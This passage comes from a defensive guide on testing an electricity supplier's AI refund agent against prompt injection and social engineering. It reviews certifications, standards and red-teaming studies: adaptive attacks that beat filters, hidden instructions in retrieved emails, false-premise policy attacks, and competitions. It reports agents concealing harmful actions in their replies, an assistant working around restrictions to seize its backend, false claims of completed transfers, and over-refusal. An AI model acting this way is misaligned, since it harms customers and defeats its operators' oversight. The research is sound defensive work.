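The laboratory pays for the test, and vendors cannot influence the scores except by disputing them with evidence. But it sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing. Vendors with good scores have more reason to buy that right, so a buyer should look for the comparative report instead of relying on an advertised score.

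That report does not seem to have appeared, so the test's scenarios cannot yet help anyone choose a filter. SecureIQLab (2026) promised results in time for the Black Hat security conference that summer. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), an entry in the public test register of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, gives 20 July as the publication date.

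SecureIQLab has published results from a different test, of 12 cloud services that screen traffic to websites and to the interfaces programs use to exchange data. The test included some attacks on language models. SecureIQLab reports that nine of the 12 products scored 100% on defence against prompt injection and the lowest scored 35%. The scores alone do not show whether most of the products are strong or the attacks were easy. The laboratory left the language-model results out of each product's overall security score, so a service could rank well overall and still miss most injections. Each product was also tested on the same 1,452 harmless requests, which did not include the language-model cases. Four products blocked none of these requests, and one blocked 275, or 18.9%.

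NSS Labs (2026) describes eight areas of testing, among them prompt injection, data theft, agents' use of tools, and performance. The programme runs hundreds of thousands of attack variations, though these may include many rewordings of the same trick. Vendors do not see all the test cases beforehand, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test. But the laboratory matches the testing to the features that each vendor publicly documents. If a vendor makes no claim about tool calls, its product may have no result for them, so a buyer comparing two reports has to look for missing results as well as poor ones. NSS Labs, too, appears to have published a method but no product results so far.

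### Assessing a product claim by claim

Under the Principles Based Assurance method of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), an assessor grades a vendor's individual claims about a product instead of working through a fixed checklist. NCSC-approved test facilities carry out the assessments. In November 2026, one of these facilities, the security company NCC Group, completed an assessment of a gateway made by FIOR, a British firm founded in 2025. The gateway identifies AI agents and blocks actions that exceed their permissions. It could enforce the $100 limit if placed between the electricity supplier's agent and its refund tool, even if an attack on the agent had succeeded.

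According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, NCC Group assessed 72 claims about version 26.2 of the gateway, using evidence that FIOR supplied. The claims included secure development, distribution, vulnerability handling, support, data protection and logging. NCC Group found none unmet and placed one in doubt, because FIOR had not shown that people with disabilities could install, use and maintain the product securely.

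The assessment examines whether the gateway can protect itself against common cyberattacks. It does not establish that every advertised security function works, or that the gateway stops every harmful action by an agent. It is also not a certification, although FIOR may use the label "NCSC CRTF – Cyber Resilience Assessed". A buyer who saw that label and "72 claims, none unmet" might assume that someone had tested the gateway against a hijacked agent, but the method does not require such a test.

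Unlike a badge, claim-by-claim grading lets readers compare the published findings with the marketing. FIOR said no information leaves the customer's organisation, but the assessment report documents outbound connections from the gateway to a control system hosted by FIOR, without specifying what data they carry. Biometric Update points out that the claim therefore needs clarification. The assessment's scope is also unusually precise. Its findings apply only to version 26.2, and later releases need a new assessment.

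### What public rules require

ETSI EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, comes closest among the public rules to requiring attack tests by outsiders. Developers must test a system as part of a security assessment before they release it, and operators must test it before they deploy it. Independent testers are only recommended ("should" instead of "shall"), so the supplier could meet the testing requirement with its own staff. The standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding.

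Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The Article sets no pass mark and does not itself require outside testing.

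In March 2026, SecureIQLab overstated the Act's requirements when it told prospective customers that organisations would have to demonstrate by 2 August 2026 that their high-risk systems had been independently evaluated. For most high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment or credit scoring, the provider may carry out the conformity assessment itself. Biometric systems can need assessment by an outside body, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices follows the procedures for those products.

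The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These duties probably would not apply to the electricity supplier's agent. The Act lists safety components in the supply of electricity, but an agent that discusses bills and pays small refunds is not one.

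Where Article 15 does apply, a harmonised standard would give "appropriate" a more definite meaning. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on cybersecurity, prEN 18282. A draft gives no such presumption, so providers still have to argue from the Article's general wording.

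The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It promotes industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, along with research on their security and identity. The initiative sets no requirements of its own, so nobody can certify an agent against it. A vendor that says it is "aligned" with the initiative may have contributed to the discussions, but the claim is not evidence that anyone has tested its agent.

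### Why certified parts do not make a certified agent

Even if the electricity supplier buys a filter that blocked every injection in a laboratory and obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an attacker might still get a refund from the supplier's agent in several ways.

The engineers may have connected the filter only to the chat window. In the laboratory, the product inspected everything that retrieval fetched, but at the supplier, passages from the mailbox would go straight to the model, including the email about a meter reading with its hidden instruction to credit the sender's account. Even a properly connected filter would correctly let through the man posing as a husband, because his request contains no injection. Whether his attack succeeds would then depend on how the agent checks identity and what the refund tool permits, neither of which the laboratory tested.

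A good result can also stop applying when the filter's settings change. The score is for the vendor's default settings, and the supplier's staff will probably loosen them if the filter blocks too many honest customers.

Blocking attacks also doesn't guarantee that the agent still does its job. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with PromptGuard, a tool that discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own defence. But the agent completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time, because the discarded documents also held the data it needed. Without an attack, the same small model completed about 62% of tasks. At the electricity supplier, such a filter would discard the meter reading along with the hidden instruction in the same email, so the customer's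 bill would not be corrected. A test of the filter alone would still count this as a success.

The management certificate can show that the supplier has a procedure for assessing the agent's risks without showing that the procedure found the open mailbox. In conventional security, SecureIQLab (2026) reports that twelve cloud firewalls averaged 94.3% on compliance and 48.7% against advanced evasion techniques, which disguise an attack to get it past a firewall. These were network products, so the figures do not carry over to AI agents or to audits of management. But they show that a group of products can score well against a list of requirements and badly against an attacker trying to get past the products.

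The supplier can still use both documents in a test of its agent. The testers should be able to learn from the management records who may change the system prompt and which risks the staff have already considered. They can see in the filter's results which attacks got through in the laboratory, and start by sending those through the mailbox and the phone line as well as the chat window. Afterwards they can check the ledger for refunds that the agent should not have paid.

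## Testing resistance to direct injection and social engineering

A tester can use the chat window, as any customer could, to try to get money or information that the electricity supplier's agent should not give. The same test set-up works for direct prompt injection and social engineering, though social engineering is harder to judge.

### A single test run

The goal of a test has to be specific enough to check. If the tester wants to know whether the agent will pay a refund to a stranger, the goal could be a refund of any size from a test account registered to somebody else. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing automated attack tools, fixes both the goal and the starting state of every run. A refund paid in one run changes the ledger, and perhaps the agent's memory, so without a reset the next run would test a slightly different system.

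The tester then writes an opening message, which might imitate an official notice about a new refund policy or complain about a double payment. The test may end with the agent's reply or continue over several turns. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to 30 turns in its attacks on customer-service agents, whereas *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) scored only the agent's first reply. One-message tests are cheap and easy to compare, but they miss attacks in which a customer chats for ten minutes before mentioning money or asks again after a refusal.

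The tester's knowledge of the system also affects the result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only a system's final answers from those who also see the model's numerical scores, and from those with complete access to the model. For the supplier's agent, it probably matters more whether the tester has read the refund policy, the system prompt and the filter's documentation. A real attacker can spend months working out the rules by trial and error, while a hired tester might have a week, which can justify giving the tester these documents even though a customer does not have them.

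A stopping rule determines when the tester stops, which could be after the first refund, after 200 conversations or when the budget runs out. Unless the tester reports the rule, readers can't tell whether "no successful attacks" means a month of testing or an afternoon. Human testers also need limits for safety, especially under AIUC-1, where AIUC attacks the production system and a careless tester could open a real household's record. An article on Mondaq, a site for legal and professional commentary, describes an assessment in which the testers first established the test accounts, the data they could access, the prohibited actions and the conditions for stopping.

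Finally, a judge decides whether the attack worked. Zhou and colleagues base this decision on execution records and the state of the application. An agent may claim to have disclosed a secret when it has not, and a timeout does not show that the agent resisted. If 40 of the tester's 500 messages never reached the supplier's agent, they are neither successes nor failures. Counting them as passed tests would make the agent look stronger than it is.

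### Where the attacks come from

| Source of attacks | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static test set | Low once somebody has written it | Only the attacks on the list | High: every agent and version can face the same messages |
| Automated adaptive attacker | Computing time, and skilled staff to set it up | Many variations, mostly of known tricks | Moderate: the procedure is repeatable, but results vary between runs |
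| Human red team | High, and it rises with every new test | Widest, including routes that nobody had listed | Low: results depend on who takes part and how hard they try |

Static test sets let a certifier test every client the same way and compare results from one quarter to the next, but developers can train a model or a filter on the same attacks.

An automated adaptive attacker is usually another language model working in a loop. In Nasr and colleagues' search method, a model writes several candidate attacks and tries them on the target. It gets back the target's output and a score from 1 to 10, then writes new candidates based on earlier attempts. In their reinforcement-learning method, the attacking model's weights also change as it learns which messages work.

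If such a tool finds nothing, the agent may have resisted the attacks, or the tool may have missed a weakness. Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark to distinguish these explanations by testing the attack tools. A tester could check this more roughly by running the tool on a copy of the supplier's agent with weakened refund rules. If the tool can't get a refund there either, its failure against the real agent is only weak evidence that the agent is resistant.

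Human testers can follow up on whatever the agent reveals. The testers in the Mondaq article gained full control of a consumer assistant's backend using only its chat interface. When a restriction blocked them, the assistant often looked for a way around it, because its developers had configured it to be resourceful. A fixed list of messages would probably not have found this route, since each step depended on the one before.

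### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against injection and jailbreaking. The creators of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The table shows results for seven defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as managing email and travel. All seven protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static test used one fixed attack template. The adaptive attacker had up to 800 tries at each scenario and needed only one to work. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

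| Defence | How it works | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
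| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON had perfect scores against static attacks, so an evaluator who ran only that test could have reported both as robust. GPT-5 Mini also blocked every static attack without any added defence, but the adaptive attacker succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios.

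The other five defences did no better. The paper on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks on two other training methods, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, succeeded every time. Up to 98% of attacks succeeded against RPO, an optimised safety prompt. Data Sentinel tests whether an input makes a model fail to repeat a secret key. Its paper reported almost no missed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case.

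These percentages do not apply directly to the supplier's chat window. In AgentDojo, the hostile text arrives in a tool's output, which is indirect injection. But RPO and Circuit Breakers also failed against attacks that came from the user. The automated attackers could see the filters' confidence scores, which a customer would not see. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3, the attack success rate rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew exactly how MELON worked.

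Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, without telling them which challenges had a defence. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and an automated search method attacked, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of them might try a scenario that the search attempted once. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A certifier that hires two or three testers should expect results closer to those of these individuals than of the whole group, and has good reason to run an automated attacker as well.

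Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust. How much a failed attack shows depends on how hard the testers tried. A certificate that reports a low attack success rate therefore needs to give the number of tries, the method and what the testers knew. A buyer can learn more from "nobody succeeded in 800 adaptive tries per task by testers who had read the policy" than from thousands of passed static tests.

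### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute organised a much larger public test between 8 March and 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a set of rules and a goal for the attacker. They hid the models' names, and participants could use immediate feedback to revise their attacks. Automated judges made the first decision, and experts from the institute ruled on appeals.

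Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The average success rate per session was 12.7%. The success rate per goal was 100%, because participants got every model to commit every kind of violation they tried. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 3.4% figure and leave out the other two.

Attacks through the conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while instructions hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised payment, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. A test confined to the supplier's chat window would therefore probably miss the more effective attacks. The lower rate is still a concern for an agent that handles many thousands of conversations a month, because an attacker can reuse a message that works.

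Some attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. Zou and colleagues collected 4,700 successful attacks into a benchmark and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attack per goal produced violations for 20% to 60% of the goals, depending on the model, and with ten attacks per goal most models came close to 100%. A static test set can therefore be demanding if it is new and came from skilled attackers. The organisers planned to publish the test cases but also run a private leaderboard, so that developers could not score well just by tuning their models to known attacks. Certifiers have the same reason to keep some test cases secret.

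The competition did not test complete deployments, so its results are better evidence about models restrained only by written rules. In one scenario, the instructions forbade a medical clerk agent to look up any patient except the current user, but nothing in the published set-up suggests that the lookup tool enforced this. If the supplier's account tool opens only the logged-in customer's record, the same attack would fail however badly the model behaved.

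Later rounds have focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers 13 models. NIST, the US standards institute, counts more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people, with at least one success against every model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public bug bounty on agents in production. Gray Swan opened a new challenge with $300,000 in prizes in October, according to its *Latest News*. The spring 2025 contest still seems to be the main public source on human attacks through the conversation, although its models are now old.

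### A plausible story

Social engineering gives a filter much less evidence of an attack than direct injection does. Suppose a chat user writes that she paid her bill twice, gives an account number and asks for $62 back. The same conversation, word for word, could come from an account holder who did pay twice and is owed the refund, or from a thief who found the account number on a discarded bill.

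The judge therefore needs facts that are not in the transcript. Before the run, the tester has to record who the caller really is, what the account holder has paid and what the supplier's policy allows. Afterwards, the judge compares the account with its state before the run. A refund to the wrong person is a success for the attacker even if the agent was polite and asked two security questions. If the agent promises a refund that never reaches the ledger, the tester should record that as a separate fault.

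Sometimes an attacker gets the money even though the agent follows its policy, for example by posing as the account holder's husband and giving the correct date of birth. A judge who checks only whether the agent obeyed its policy would count this as a passed test. The supplier still needs to know about it, because no change to the model will fix it.

Nakash and colleagues at IBM Research tested whether a customer could get an agent to take actions its policy forbids. They started from an existing benchmark of airline and retail customer service, in which a language model plays the customer. For the airline tasks, they ran an agent that ignored the policy, compared its actions with the permitted ones and checked the differences by hand. This gave them 20 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. An attack succeeds only if the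 agent carries out the forbidden action, because merely confusing the agent gains the attacker nothing.

One attacking system reads the agent's policy before starting a conversation. One part picks out the relevant rules, another generates a false premise, and a third lists true facts to avoid mentioning. To cancel a ticket, for example, the system might claim to have bought insurance, cite a medical reason and leave out the fare type. Against an agent running on GPT-4o, it succeeded in 70.0% of attempts, compared with 50.0% for emotional appeals and 47.5% for direct injection. A well-known jailbreak succeeded in 35.0%, below the 42.5% for a simulated customer who used no special tactics. Without the part that analyses the policy, the system's rate fell to 55.0%. Testing only with a list of injection strings could therefore seriously underestimate the risk from a customer who has read the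 policy.

In the retail tasks, the agent had to authenticate customers before taking sensitive actions. GPT-4o gave in to only 2.5% of attempts, although the weakest model gave in to 31.7%. A likely reason for the lower rates is that the agent can follow "authenticate first" as a procedure, whereas when a customer claims to have bought insurance, it has to doubt them and look for evidence. The comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, but it supports turning the supplier's refund policy into checks against the payment record wherever possible.

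Zhang ran a narrower test, sending 100 scripted messages from customers seeking undeserved benefits, across ten kinds of service, to five models. Two of those five models also graded each first reply from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a successful attack. Airline support was the easiest to exploit, and splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces was the most consistently effective technique. Because the agents had no tools, the results show what an agent might agree to, which matters if the supplier has to honour its promises, but not whether any money would be paid out.

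*SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) tested newer models as personal assistants that control a user's money and data. An attacker, played by GPT-5.4, impersonates people the user might trust and moves from small requests to large ones. An attack succeeds if the environment's logs show an unauthorised transfer or a leak of sensitive information. On the 160 Chinese tasks, the attacker's success rate was 16.9% against GPT-6, the most resistant model, and 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, the least resistant. GPT-6 was not tested on the 160 English tasks, where success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

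Every standard model checked less than a third of the claims it could have verified. DeepSeek-v4 checked most often, at 31.6%, but still gave in to the attacker in 75.0% of tasks. In the hardest tasks, accomplices controlled the channels the agent might use for checking and confirmed the attacker's story. A tester could imitate this on the supplier's agent by having an accomplice answer the phone number on file.

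He and colleagues also repeated the attacks with injected commands in the same conversation. The success rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6. It may have fallen because a crude command to ignore safety rules alerts a model that would have believed the story alone. A model that scores well on one kind of attack still needs to be tested on the other.

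Simulated customers make these tests affordable, but they leave out much of what real fraudsters do. A fraudster can phone the supplier's staff, learn how they verify callers, and use that in the chat a week later. Some have a real bill or a relative's password. Nakash and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker doesn't adapt to the outcome of earlier attempts and that a synthetic environment may miss the creativity of real attackers. A simulated customer without a plan may also mention the fact that disqualifies its request, which makes the agent look more careful than it is. The supplier would probably learn more from a few days with people who have investigated refund fraud than from another thousand simulated conversations.

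### Scoring honest customers as well

A test has to include legitimate requests as well as attacks, because an agent that refuses every refund has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The best legitimate requests closely match the attacks. For every impostor who asks for $62, a genuine customer asks for $62 in similar words, with a payment record that supports the claim. To do well on both, an agent has to check who is asking and what they paid rather than react to the word "refund".

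Some of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested sharply reduced the number of ordinary tasks an agent completed. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks without a defence and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. Of the defences in the table, adaptive attacks succeeded least often against PIGuard, at 71%, but this may be partly because it blocks so much. PromptGuard had little effect on task completion but also did little to stop the static attack.

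Low attack success rates in *SEA* should be read with similar care. GPT-6 resisted most of the attacks although it verified only 13.8% of the claims it could have checked. An assistant that turns down requests without checking them may also turn down honest ones. Adding a safety prompt to GPT-5.4 cut the attacker's success from 18.1% to 0.6%, but this figure doesn't measure whether the assistant would still pay a genuine bill. *SEA* does count a related fault, claiming to have done something without doing it, which Claude Opus 4.6 did 195 times on the Chinese tasks. Falsely reporting a completed transfer would stop a theft, but it would also leave an honest customer waiting for money.

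The organisers of the 2025 competition set aside $10,000 for finding over-refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests. According to the contest's page, Gray Swan offered $500 to each of the 20 people who found the most valid and distinct cases. The UK and US government institutes helped judge the cases (Gray Swan, 2025). A certifier could also pay its testers for finding both over-refusals and successful attacks.

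Testers should separately count the requests that the agent passes to an employee. A transfer may be the right answer for a caller who has lost access to her email and can't prove who she is. But an agent that transfers a third of all callers leaves staff with too much of the work the supplier bought it to do.

How many wrongful refusals are acceptable depends on how much harm an attack could do. Suppose the supplier gets 10,000 refund requests a month and ten are fraudulent. The $100 cap in the refund tool's code limits the loss from those ten to $1,000. An agent that wrongly refused 5% of the honest requests would turn away about 500 customers to prevent that loss. For requests to change the account holder's address or open a household's records, the supplier might reasonably accept far more wrongful refusals, because one successful attack could expose a family's data and no cap limits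 the harm.

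## Testing resistance to instructions hidden in documents and tool results

The electricity supplier's agent also reads text from people who never talk to it, such as strangers who email the mailbox it searches. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant text by publishing a web page that the system indexes, or by submitting it through an ordinary channel such as a product review or a support ticket. One planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

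### From an email to a refund

Consider again the email about a meter reading that ends with an instruction to credit the sender's account. Five things have to happen before the sender gets any money:

1. The email enters the document store, meaning the collection that retrieval searches.
2. Retrieval selects it for some customer's question.
3. The hidden instruction reaches the model. It won't if a filter removes it, or if the agent passes on only the first lines of each email.
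4. The model obeys, meaning that it calls the refund tool as the email asks.
5. The tool's permissions allow the payment.

The probability that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of these steps. Each is a conditional probability, which means that it counts only the cases in which all the earlier steps have already happened:

P(success) = P(enters) × P(retrieved, if it entered) × P(reaches the model, if retrieved) × P(obeyed, if it reached the model) × P(permitted, if obeyed)

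Suppose the mailbox accepts every email and no filter removes the instruction, so the first and third probabilities are 1. Retrieval fetches the email for 20% of the questions about meter readings, and the model follows the instruction in 5% of those cases. The refund tool pays half of the resulting requests, because its code rejects credits to accounts with no recent payment. The attack therefore succeeds for 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of questions. If customers ask 1,000 such questions a month, the supplier can expect about five wrongful credits.

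To save time, a tester might skip the mailbox and paste the email straight into the model's input. That test measures only the later steps and would give 0.05 × 0.50, or 2.5%, five times the 0.5% for the complete route. If the tester also replaced the refund tool with a stand-in that accepts every request, the rate would be 5%. All three figures are correct for the same agent, so a success rate for hidden instructions means little unless the tester reports where the text was inserted and what counted as success.

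The 2.5% is still worth knowing because the 20% retrieval rate depends partly on how the attacker worded the email. An attacker who learned to write emails that retrieval always fetched would raise the overall rate to 2.5%. The supplier has much more control over the last step. If the tool's code paid only credits that matched an overpayment on record, the final probability would fall close to zero however the email was worded.

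### Whether retrieval finds the planted text

Many retrieval systems represent the meaning of each text as a list of numbers called an embedding. The system calculates an embedding for the question and passes the model the few documents whose embeddings are closest to it. To reach the model, an attacker's email therefore has to be closer to the question than nearly all the genuine documents.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested how often a planted hostile text is retrieved. They used 11 public collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions for each. For each question, they planted one hostile text and checked whether it was among the five texts closest to the question. A plain hostile instruction was never among the five in any collection.

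They then used an automated search to find a short string, typically about ten tokens (words or parts of words), that brought the text closer to the question. With this string in front, retrieval found the text nearly every time on most of the collections. On the harder ones, it typically took about 15 tokens to push the success rate above 80%. The search needed no access to the documents or to the inside of the embedding model, and cost as little as $0.21 per question. So if a tester plants a plain instruction and retrieval never fetches it, that is only weak evidence that a determined attacker's text would also be missed.

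How closely the genuine documents matched the question mattered, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. An attacker would find it hard to displace the supplier's articles on duplicate payments if there are dozens of them, but much easier to get an email retrieved for a question about a discontinued meter that nobody has written about. Testers should include questions about such topics.

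The attack's success also depends on the embedding model. Strings tuned to one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's embedding model, while strings tuned to OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or that re-rank the results before passing them on, either of which might make the attack harder.

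The tests included complete email agents and used real emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. For two of the attackers' goals, the table compares hostile text placed directly in the agent's input with hostile text that the retrieval system had to find.

| Agent and attacker's goal | Text placed directly | Text found by retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one agent: run a program that steals login keys | 4% | 26% |
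| GPT-4o-mini, one agent: send on an email that copies itself | 83% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, one agent: run the key-stealing program | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, several agents: run the key-stealing program | 58% | 72% |

Retrieval found the text in nearly all of these runs, so the two columns would be almost the same if the steps were independent. Instead, the shortcut understated the risk by a factor of six in one case and overstated it in another. Some of the variation may be chance, since each figure comes from ten questions repeated five times. But the added string also changes the text the model receives, and the agent often rewrites the user's question before searching. A tester can't safely multiply a retrieval rate from one experiment by an obedience rate from another.

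The last two rows also show how much an agent's design matters. GPT-4o almost never ran the program when working alone, but usually did when several agents shared the job. Chang and colleagues suggest this happened because the agent running the code got it from a trusted teammate and never saw the hostile email or the user's question. If the supplier split its agent into one part that searches and another that pays refunds, a test of the original version would be weak evidence of the new one's resistance.

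### The 2026 competition

The fullest recent figures on how often models obey hidden instructions come from the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Agents that call tools, as the supplier's does, were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%.

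In each scenario, the organisers set up a conversation in which the agent had already fetched the email, file or web page, and the participant wrote the hostile part of that document. Because retrieval was certain, the rates measure only what happened afterwards.

The participants also had advantages that a stranger emailing the supplier would lack. They could see the whole conversation so far and knew which action they had to provoke. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally protect the models. The organisers therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, and advise against reading them as measures of security in real deployments.

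The rates were much higher when counted per scenario. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The 3.2% also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. The success rate among submissions is 12.8%. The 3.2% is probably fairer, because people had little reason to submit obvious failures.

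In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply against up to three criteria. Requiring concealment makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user typically reads the reply, not a long log of tool calls.

A wrongful credit costs the electricity supplier the same whether or not the agent mentions it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of the harmful actions passed both checks. A certifier that adopted the competition's definition of success would miss many wrongful credits, so it should report harmful actions and concealed harmful actions separately.

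#### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5.

A certifier building a static test set should take at least some attacks from the most resistant model available, because attacks collected from weak models will make an agent with a strong model look almost invulnerable. The few attacks known to succeed against a strong model are also likely to work on other models, so its developer can't treat them as a problem for its own model alone.

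One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, appeared in 63 nearly identical attacks. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If a certifier's test set contained many copies of such a template, engineers could sharply improve their agent's score by blocking that one template.

Attacks that had worked on a model did not always work again on the same model. Repeated attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half of the time, though many failed. If a supplier's agent resists a previously successful email once in a retest, that does not show that the engineers have fixed anything. The tester needs to repeat the same email several times.

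### AgentDojo and its successors

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Nasr and colleagues compared seven defences, is still a common test of resistance to hidden instructions. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and later versions contain more than 900. Each case pairs an ordinary user request with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's text where outsiders could plausibly write, such as in the body of an email.

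The environment then runs the agent with simulated tools. Afterwards, a program inspects the state of the environment, for example to check whether money has moved (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). The supplier could build a similar test from a copy of its agent, a dummy ledger and a mailbox of messages from invented customers.

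AgentDojo's built-in attacks are much less useful than its environment. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed a second language model between the tools and the agent and instructed it to remove anything suspicious from each tool's output. On an agent using GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from 58% to zero. When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83% to 74%.

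Bhagwatkar and colleagues treat that zero mainly as a sign that the benchmark is too easy, though a vendor could present it as proof of a very strong defence. They found weak attacks, software bugs and flawed measures in AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks. One of these, Agent Security Bench, counted any call to an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even when the tool did something harmless. They released corrected versions and proposed a sequence of attacks that ends with an adaptive one. Since Nasr and colleagues broke other filters on AgentDojo with adaptive attacks, certifiers should give little weight to a zero against the standard attacks.

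Hofer and colleagues ran automated attacks on 80 task pairs from AgentDojo. The more effective method was a search loop like the one Nasr and colleagues used. It succeeded in 45.2% of cases against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but in only about 5% against GPT-5. Text tuned on the small open models did not work on GPT-5, as in the competition. Testers therefore have to run the automated attacker against the supplier's actual model, even though using a small open one would be cheaper.

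*AutoDojo* (2026) builds on AgentDojo's tasks but replaces its fixed attacks with new ones, using a model to diagnose why earlier attempts failed. It omits AgentDojo's workspace tasks because the agents tested could not handle the long documents and completed none of those tasks, ordinary or hostile.

*StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDojo alongside AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which some of the third-party instructions are helpful. Real documents often contain helpful instructions too. For example, a supplier's help article might say to ask for the serial number before crediting a customer for a faulty meter. An agent that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would resist a hostile email but also fail to follow this procedure, so a good test includes both documents with helpful instructions and documents with hostile ones.

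Scores from different benchmarks are seldom comparable. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that benchmarks differ in where the hostile text enters and in what a successful attack causes. WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, counts partial progress towards the attacker's goal separately from reaching it. The equivalent for the supplier's agent would be to record the refund calls the tool rejected as well as those it paid.

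### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. The researchers reported the flaw, which they called EchoLeak, to Microsoft.

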